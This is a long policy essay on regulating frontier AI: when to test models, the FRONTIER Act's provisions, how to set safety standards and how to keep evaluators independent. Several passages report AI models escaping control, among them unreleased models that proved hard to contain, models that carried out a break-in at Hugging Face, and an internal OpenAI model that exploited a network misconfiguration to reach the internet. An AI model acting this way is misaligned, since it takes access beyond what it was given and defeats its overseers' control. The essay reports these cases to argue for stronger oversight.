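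The next opportunity to test a model comes before the company's staff and software agents start working with it. Evaluators can then check whether it gets round restrictions, steals data or interferes with the company's own research. They can't say much about how well it will resist malicious customers, because the developer may not have built the public safeguards yet. Evaluators can test that just before release, by attacking the version that customers will get, with its filters and tools in place. But delay costs the developer the most at that stage, and the model may already have done harm inside the company.

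A model can also change after release. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a "substantial modification" include publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature. Developers would have to reassess a model after such a modification, but a change counts only if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, so the rule is nearly circular. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Even good criteria would miss changes that the developer doesn't make. Customers build their own software around a model, and testers find better ways to draw out its abilities, so a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same.

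Tests at fixed intervals can catch that kind of drift. The FRONTIER Act requires an adequacy report at least every six months, and the Massachusetts provision would use a four-month cycle. But a developer can release a new model between reports. Suppose Tarn has grown into the top tier, and its evaluator reports on 1 January. Tarn finishes Tarn-4 on 10 January and releases it on 1 March. The next report may not arrive until 1 July, four months after the release. This pace is not unusual, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart.

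The bill narrows this gap by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time. An evaluator that concludes an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must also report this within seven days. Neither rule makes Tarn wait for a verdict before it releases the model. A law would therefore need to require both assessments triggered by release and assessments at intervals to catch later changes.

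### Models that stay inside the company

A release trigger also does not cover models that developers never release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

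The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how hard the models are to control. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If a law required tests only before release, a company could use these models indefinitely to write code, run experiments and help train their successors without outside evaluation. The law would also give developers a reason to keep their most worrying models in-house.

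Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that the Hugging Face incident had led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek to add language on containing models to the bill. Even as introduced, the bill would impose requirements at other times, not only when a model is released. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months, and the adequacy assessment of very large developers would also cover internal use. California has a similar three-month rule, with summaries going to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to PolicyRisk. But developers write the summaries themselves, and could use a new model for almost three months before sending one.

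It is less certain whether EU rules cover internal use. The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for a product or service supplied to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot might well qualify, while one that only does mathematical research might not. Ansari cites legal work that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but adds that nobody has properly worked out how the duties would apply to such use.

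It makes more sense to require an evaluation before a model gets access to the internet, the company's main code or the training of its successor than before any internal use. A ban on all internal use before testing would be unworkable, because a developer has to run a model to test it. Under the narrower rule, staff could try the model in an isolated environment straight away. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new regulation, considers an evaluation before a model helps build its successor more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. But Lorica doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough and asks who would set the criteria.

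Some proposals would instead require three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research. Lorica finds this less convincing because public use may not reveal what a model would do with a laboratory's research tools. It would also expose the public first to a model that might be dangerous, which seems the wrong order.

Lorica gives an example of why access is a sensible trigger for testing. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in the company's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An evaluation tied to release would have come too late to prevent this, and one tied to permission for internet access might also have missed it, because nobody had given that permission. Evaluators therefore need to test the isolated environment in which the model runs as well as the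 model itself.

### How long a useful test takes

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but had already spent five months building the test, Zero Energy. A regulator that allows four days for testing is relying on someone having already built the right test.

The time limit is less of an obstacle to repeating automated tests than it first appears, because computers can do many runs at once. If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 12 independent attempts, we can rule out only success rates above about 22% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 straight failures, which would cost about $50,000 at Zero Energy's median of $168 a run.

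Work that involves people is much harder to speed up. To compare students with and without Tarn-4, the laboratory has to recruit them, train them in safe procedures and wait while they do the work. Evaluators who get round a safeguard have to wait for the developer to repair it before they can attack it again. Elicitation also takes time, especially with an unfamiliar model. In a few days, evaluators can run the tests they already have and read some of the results. They will probably have to leave out studies with people, new tests for unexpected abilities and a second attack on repaired safeguards. The federal government's voluntary review lasts up to 30 days, which is long enough for more of this work but not for building another Zero Energy.

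The FRONTIER Act also gives a developer up to 14 days after an adequacy report to describe its corrections, and the evaluator another seven to judge them. If the student study takes eight weeks and Tarn and the laboratory use all 21 days, the laboratory gives its opinion on the corrections 11 weeks after it receives the model. For a release on 1 March, Tarn would have to hand the model over in mid-December.

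If the laboratory had notice of the training run, it could design the study and recruit students while Tarn-4 was still in training. It could run the study on a nearly finished version, then use the last few weeks to check whether the final model did any better.

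## Setting the standard a model must meet

The laboratory's results count as a failure only if someone decided beforehand how much help is too much. Otherwise Tarn and its critics will argue over where the limit should have been. Developers' safety frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which only postpone that argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that whether anyone can enforce a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations depends on defining its terms precisely.

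The law also has to settle the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is unclear. A model that fails a dangerous task twelve times in twelve attempts could still have a success rate of about 22%. On that evidence, the model passes if the regulator must show that it can do the task, but fails if the developer must show that it can't. OpenAI took the stricter approach with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened security because it could not rule out a Critical rating. Evidence about AI models is often unclear, so this choice may decide more cases than exactly where the limit is set.

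### Four kinds of standard

The easiest standard to write is one that holds the developer to its own framework. The burden is then on the auditor to find a broken promise, and the developer needs only good records. It can keep a promise that senior staff will review the results before release by holding one meeting. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to publish the risk thresholds they use, but lets them choose those thresholds unless the regulator's minimum requirements narrow the choice. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days afterwards to publish a justification. Tarn could therefore raise its virology threshold on 28 February, release Tarn-4 on 1 March and publish its justification at the end of March.

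A capability threshold set by someone else removes that freedom. Under the rule for Tarn-4, a model may at most double what novices can achieve. This is fairly easy to check and doesn't require estimating how many people want to make a virus. But Tarn can still meet the rule on paper by choosing which novices to test. If it recruits third-year biology students who reach step seven with a search engine and step thirteen with Tarn-4, the ratio falls from 3.25 to 1.9 and the model passes. A careless attempt to draw out the model's abilities would also lower the ratio. A threshold measures only what a model can do, so the law needs a separate rule for judging the model's safeguards.

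Regulators can instead limit the estimated risk. Aviation authorities do this for aircraft systems, where a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such figures with test data on pumps, wiring and software. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a developer would have to multiply guesses. Suppose that 100 people a year try to use Tarn-4 to make a virus, 2% get past its safeguards, and 1% of those succeed. The yearly chance of at least one success is then about 2%. If Tarn's analysts lower the last guess from 1% to 0.4%, the estimate drops to 0.8%, below a limit of 1%, though the model is the same. Requiring the developer to produce an estimate therefore demands little if the reviewer has no better numbers to challenge it with.

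A more demanding standard is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator can't go ahead until a reviewer accepts it. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For Tarn-4, the argument might be that novices can't get dangerous help because the filters block it, that the filters work because skilled attackers failed to beat them, and that nobody can avoid the filters because the weights are secure. A reviewer can challenge each step, and Tarn has the burden of proof.

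Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser had approved their work. An AI developer whose model has been widely used without disaster could easily make the same assumption.

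These standards work better together. A capability threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need a safety case, and with a numerical limit, even a rough one, the reviewer knows what the case has to show. The developer's own framework is useful evidence about how the company works, but a poor choice for the standard.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires evaluators to judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Evaluators must consider the probability and size of both, but the bill does not require any particular way of comparing them.

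One method is to compare a model's risks and benefits in dollars. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an incident that kills 1,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024, so the expected cost is $137 million a year. If the model's benefits are worth $2 billion a year, it would pass even if the yearly chance of the incident were 14%.

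The value of a statistical life comes largely from the payment people accept for small risks to themselves. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying for $137 a year, together they receive $13.7 million for one expected death. This figure works well for deciding whether to fit a guard rail, but it is a poor guide to what 1,000 people would accept for a risk of all dying in one event, particularly if they had never used the product or agreed to the risk.

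The sum also leaves out injuries, economic disruption and anything worse than the chosen scenario. Including a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people raises the expected cost by $13.7 billion, so the model fails. The model would pass if that chance were one in a million, but evaluators have no test that can distinguish between the two probabilities. Assessing each model separately also misses their combined risk. If ten developers each have a model with an independent 1% yearly risk, the chance of at least one such disaster is nearly 10% a year.

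A less obvious weakness is that the definition compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, preventing expected deaths valued at $123 million. A sensible company would buy it, and so would most regulators. But the benefits already outweighed the risk without it, so an evaluator who follows the definition literally has no grounds to call the developer's mitigation inadequate.

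Regulators still have good reason to count benefits. No useful model has zero risk, and a rule that ignored benefits would treat a model that speeds up vaccine research like one that writes advertisements. Blocking a model can also lead to deaths, for instance if hospitals could have used it to find security holes before criminals did. Drug regulators accept serious side effects when the disease is worse. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a patient usually stands to gain from a risky drug and can refuse it, while a bystander in a pandemic has neither advantage.

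British industrial safety policy shows how to count benefits without letting them excuse any level of risk. The Health and Safety Executive has treated the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. Below that limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The hypothetical model's 1% risk is fifty times the limit, so the model would fail however much it earned. The second part of the rule would require the $5 million safeguard. Applying such a limit to AI would still involve guesswork, but people would at least argue about the probability rather than how much revenue makes up for it.

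### What counts as a catastrophe

The harm must pass the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also come about in one of a few ways: the model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; acts in a way that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

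A great deal of harm falls below the bill's threshold. Suppose criminals use a model to attack thirty hospitals in separate incidents, and two patients die in each. Sixty people die, but no single incident reaches the threshold. Prosecutors might argue that the whole campaign is one incident, but the bill doesn't define "incident". Its definition of property excludes lost share value, so an attack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion would not count on that basis. Nor would a theft of medical records that damaged nobody's property, however many patients it exposed. The bill also excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form without a foundation model. It is debatable whether this exclusion covers a clear set of instructions that a model compiles from scattered laboratory tips.

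A high threshold keeps a demanding regime focused on a few extreme dangers and leaves ordinary fraud and injury to the courts and consumer regulators that already deal with them. The government would still hear about smaller events. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four triggers for reporting a "critical safety incident" require no harm. One of those three is loss of control of a model, which the commentary reads as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

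Combined with the benefit test, however, the line makes the comparison lopsided, because all of a model's expected benefits count in its favour but only catastrophic risks count against it. If a model brought $2 billion in benefits and helped swindlers steal $900 million through thousands of small frauds, the evaluator would count the full $2 billion and ignore the frauds. Congress could correct this by requiring evaluators to subtract ordinary harms from the benefits, without asking them to police those harms.

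### Thresholds that moved

Developers that write their own standards can change them, and they are most tempted to do so when a model is about to reach a limit. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only if a model scored High or below with its safeguards in place. The April 2025 version allowed work on a Critical model to continue if the safeguards were strong enough, and OpenAI applied this newer rule to Astra. Astra would not necessarily have failed the older rule, because its safeguards might have lowered its score.

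The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could change the risk everyone already faced. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra warning, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite could make the rules stricter, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in, but the company was revising its standard while its first Critical model was waiting for release.

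Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, according to the version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for the company's more dangerous models, which no longer had to be protected against theft by certain employees with access to systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

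Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. It had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become "less safe". Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It had issued three more versions by 26 May, according to its own list.

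Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. A critic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects more precisely that the company could have started with a pledge conditional on what its rivals did, but presented the pledge as unconditional. The complaint is fair, because outsiders had judged Anthropic partly by the pledge as written.

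Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause still has some force, because such a promise puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when competitors haven't made it. But this is an argument for a common standard that no single developer can rewrite. The company still showed some restraint after dropping the promise. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

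Some revisions are honest corrections, because the thresholds of 2023 were guesses about models nobody had built. A law could allow corrections while making last-minute ones pointless. If the FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay for changes to coverage thresholds also applied when a developer loosened a safety threshold, Tarn-4 would still have to meet the old one. Developers could tighten their thresholds immediately.

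### Who writes the standard

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to make the final decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development. According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a qualified agency would administer capability thresholds and could block even the training of a model that lacked matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers for making models safer.

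David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his objection to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. However, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would have exempted most of those makers, because it covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, but extending the rules to cover them would worsen the cost problem Sacks describes.

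Capture can also work through the content of a standard. If an agency copied Anthropic's existing tests, Anthropic would pass on the first day while its rivals rebuilt their procedures. But some of the plan's other terms are odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The best safeguard is probably to make the agency publish its reasons and take evidence from Anthropic's competitors and critics before it adopts a test.

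Other critics think the industry already has too much freedom. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies cannot restrain themselves when their moral concerns conflict with their commercial interests, and notes that Amodei's worries did not delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Replying to Amodei's September essay, which compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors, Karpf says that bank supervisors matter because the government backs them with serious penalties. The November plan addresses much of this objection by including a power to block training. The objection applies better to OpenAI's proposal of the same day for shared limits on superintelligence, which, as Parekh points out, names no enforcer.

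Companies know things that officials don't. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for the dangers. A law written then could easily have produced pointless compliance work. Officials' lack of information is a good reason to make developers hand over their data and explain their methods, but developers can do both without choosing the pass mark.

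The FRONTIER Act gives much of the work to private evaluators. Licence applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether these are adequate. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, welcomes the combination of one public standard with competing methods because it avoids writing a single test into law. But that standard, the benefit test, is loose enough that two competent evaluators could reach opposite conclusions. One could value each death at $13.7 million and pass the model with a 1% yearly risk, while another could apply the British limit and fail it. The Under Secretary could prevent this through the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill calls for but leaves almost entirely undefined.

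Writing the details into the statute would avoid that uncertainty, but they could become outdated long before Congress changed them. In 1958 Congress barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the rule came to cover some negligible risks, but Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996. An AI test could go out of date much faster, since OpenAI needed only one new generation of models to beat Zero Energy.

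Agency rules are easier to update. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. The same official would also license evaluators, define which modifications count and review incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes this workload in detail. An overworked office may adopt whatever the industry drafts, and a political appointee with the power to tighten rules can usually weaken them as well.

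Congress could therefore decide the parts that depend on values and leave the technical parts to the agency. The statute would state the greatest risk the public should bear and place the burden of proof on the developer. The agency would set the tests and capability thresholds, and the statute would include a default threshold that applied if the agency missed its deadline. In Tarn's case, Congress would have decided that Tarn must show its model is safe enough, and the agency would have decided, a year before the release, that doubling a novice's progress was too much.

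## Choosing who does the testing and who pays

If the law says that Tarn-4 may at most double a novice's progress, someone has to recruit the students, run the comparison and report the ratio. Tarn wants a low ratio, and under most current proposals it would also choose the laboratory. Almost everyone in the debate wants evaluators to be independent, but they mean different things by the word, and an evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it can't examine a company's unreleased models unless the company gives it access.

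### The parts of independence

Suppose four laboratories can test Tarn-4, and one has a reputation for easy tests. Tarn can hire that laboratory without bribing anyone. The other three will work out why they lost the contract, which gives them a reason to make their own tests easier. Letting Tarn dismiss its evaluator has much the same effect, even if a government agency chose the evaluator.

A company can in effect dismiss an unpaid evaluator by withdrawing its access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators have told her that they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Gyges (2026) similarly complains in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic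 that Anthropic can't revoke. This is legally true, but a company that publicly dismissed a well-known evaluator would have to explain why, whereas not inviting it back the next year would attract less attention.

Most people agree that an evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on its verdict, but a flat fee only partly solves the problem. If Tarn pays a testing laboratory $3 million a year and decides each year whether to renew, a harsh report could cost the laboratory next year's $3 million, even though nothing in the contract ties the fee to results.

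Other business between an evaluator and a developer can matter more than the testing fee. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, would rule out evaluators that have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, as well as evaluators that developers own or govern.

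Anthropic's criteria are looser on this point. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture also announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring the AI company's models to business customers. Accenture has about $70 billion in yearly revenue and hardly depends on Anthropic, so it can meet Anthropic's criterion, but it would probably fail the Forum's.

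Staff can have conflicts of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026) found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A tester could therefore evaluate Tarn-4 while discussing a job at Tarn. Accounting rules address part of this problem. An American firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. An AI law could adopt a similar rule. It could also require testers to disclose job talks, which would cost little and wouldn't shrink the pool of testers.

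Tarn has good reasons to see a draft of the laboratory's report, since it may contain mistakes or details that would help an attacker. But if Tarn sees the draft in private, it can persuade the laboratory to change "failed" to "needs improvement" without anyone else knowing. A record of Tarn's comments, and of what the laboratory changed in response, would help a regulator tell whether the laboratory had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure. If the two still disagree at the end, it matters who may publish. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic, but if an evaluator has no right to publish, customers may never see its verdict, however honest it is.

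### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence that these arrangements change what auditors write comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. At most of these plants, a certified private auditor visits three times a year, measures water and air pollutants, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and some could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements.

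*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, almost twice the 24,000 that the other plants reported paying on average. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat tests got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

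Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new one, the figure was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest reading. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the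 effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that reporting became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that the plants became much cleaner.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped by itself, because reported pollution jumped when it began. The changes also support each other. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Even with repeat tests, an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose their auditors.

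### What would work for AI

Random assignment and central payment could work for AI with little change. An agency could charge every covered developer a fee, pay evaluators from the pooled money and pick each evaluator at random from a list of qualified candidates. Tarn could object to its evaluator only by showing a real conflict of interest. Repeating a test is in one respect easier than in Gujarat, because a second laboratory can test an identical copy of Tarn-4, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week.

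Paying evaluators for accuracy is much harder to copy. Two competent AI evaluators may get different results for the same model, as Irregular and AISI did for GPT-6 Astra, whereas two competent chemists who sample the same pipe should get about the same number. If the agency paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to run the same familiar tests, and nobody would gain by finding a new danger. It might be better to pay a bonus for any serious finding that a second evaluator can reproduce.

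Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms, whereas the strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act would probably cover fewer than ten companies. If an evaluator writes two reports a year and the agency repeats a random fifth of all reports, the evaluator has a 64% chance of not being checked that year. The agency would have to repeat most of the reports to create the same pressure as in Gujarat. A purely random choice of evaluator could also send a cybersecurity firm to test a model's virology, so the agency would need to draw from evaluators with the right skills, and there might be only two or three.

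Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that fined polluters and could shut them down. Without those penalties, more accurate audits might not have reduced pollution.

### Four possible judges

A government can test models itself, license private evaluators, let developers hire whomever they like, or assign the testing to a body that the industry pays for collectively. These options differ in how independent the evaluators are, among other things.

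| Model | Skill | Pay | Secrecy | Capacity | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High if it can recruit | Taxpayers | Can use classified information | Depends on its budget | High |
| Licensed private evaluators | Varies above a legal minimum | Developers, directly or through a pooled fee | Need strong security and perhaps clearances | Small now; fees could help it grow | Moderate, through licensing |
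| Evaluators hired by the developer | Often high, but the developer judges it | The developer or donors | Access on the developer's terms | Small now; quick to start | Low |
| Industry-funded body | Could match developers' salaries | Developers collectively | Holds every member's secrets in one place | Potentially large | Moderate; depends on its board and overseer |

A government institute has no clients to lose, and it can combine test results with secret knowledge about weapons that a private firm may never see. Britain's AISI has also shown that a public body can build a test as hard as Zero Energy. But politicians control the institute. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead CAISI, because of his previous work for Anthropic. A conflict-of-interest rule written in advance might also have excluded Burns, but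 it would have treated a former Google employee the same way, so people would have had less reason to suspect that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic decided the matter. CAISI's $15 million budget is another obstacle, though Congress could increase it more easily than it could limit political influence.

One advantage of having developers hire their evaluators is that some already do. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, including to information that can't be published for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic had no legal duty to do this and could have offered much less. But we can't learn much from this arrangement about what would happen if Anthropic badly wanted a different verdict, and a less scrupulous developer could use the same arrangement with a weaker evaluator.

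Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the industry-funded option in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would pay for talented staff and large amounts of computing power. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before entering the US market. The body would write its first tests in consultation with developers and later build secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

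By contrast, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that the federal agency Amodei wants could block a release from its first day. Hassabis's approach may be easier to get past a White House that, as Curi reports, would prefer the industry to find ways to police itself. His approach also stops developers from choosing their own evaluators. If all developers pay into one fund and use the same tester, Tarn can't reward a lenient tester with another contract the next year.

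But the companies might still influence the tester collectively. Kahn reports several complaints about FINRA, including a former enforcement chief's view that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG, a consultancy, thought at least 13 deserved the label. Zero is strikingly low, even though SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities and so has its own reasons to want stricter enforcement.

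The body's independence would depend heavily on how it is funded. If five companies each voluntarily paid a fifth of the budget, any one of them could threaten to withdraw its share. A levy fixed by law would remove that threat. A board with a majority from outside the companies would also help, but Hassabis says only that the board would "include" independent experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, wants a clear route from voluntary to compulsory testing, and independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards.

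These bodies could split the work. A government institute could handle the tests that involve weapons secrets, choose which private evaluator does the rest, and repeat some of that evaluator's work. This would need far fewer civil servants than if the institute tested every model itself, and developers would have no say in who tested their models.

### The FRONTIER Act's evaluators

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would use licensed private evaluators. An applicant for a license must submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. It must also show the Under Secretary that it is independent from "the artificial intelligence industry". The licensing rules must require evaluators to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

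Requiring independence from the whole industry is stricter than requiring independence from one client. It could bar a firm that consults for Google from assessing OpenAI, which seems sensible, since the firm might judge its client's rival too harshly. But no evaluator could meet the requirement if it were taken literally, because evaluators will earn their fees from AI developers. The bill gives no figure for how much of that income is too much, so the Under Secretary will have to decide.

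Each very large developer chooses its own licensed evaluator, and the bill doesn't stop it from hiring a different one the following year. The bill's clause on yearly compliance audits forbids payment that depends on the results, and forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. The section on adequacy assessments has neither ban, though the judgement there is harder and the stakes are higher. The Under Secretary could add both through the conflict-of-interest rules, but it would be safer for Congress to write them into that section.

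The bill requires evaluators to send each assessment report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer can't delay a bad report or negotiate the final version before officials see it. The bill doesn't mention earlier drafts, however. The evaluator sends its opinion of the developer's proposed corrections to the developer, which must include it in its own report to the government or risk the bill's daily fines. It would be simpler for the evaluator to send that opinion to both at once. The developer also publishes the public version and decides what to redact. It must explain the redactions, and federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review any that look too broad.

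An evaluator can lose its licence if it departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the evaluator has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The evaluator can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This gives evaluators a welcome reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness. A report on Tarn-4 that recommends 200 corrections would protect the evaluator's licence, but Tarn's engineers may not know which five matter.

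The threat of revocation may also be weakest when it is most needed. If only three evaluators have licences and one of them assesses half the industry, an Under Secretary who revokes its licence leaves several developers without an evaluator. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving large American companies with four major audit firms to choose from.

Lawsuits wouldn't add much pressure on evaluators. If a model contributes to a catastrophe, victims could sue its licensed evaluator only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack couldn't sue the evaluator. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. The definition covers someone who intentionally pursues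 a wrongful purpose, knows there is no justification and disregards an obvious risk, so even grossly careless testing probably wouldn't qualify. An evaluator that followed all the applicable rules would automatically be protected from liability.

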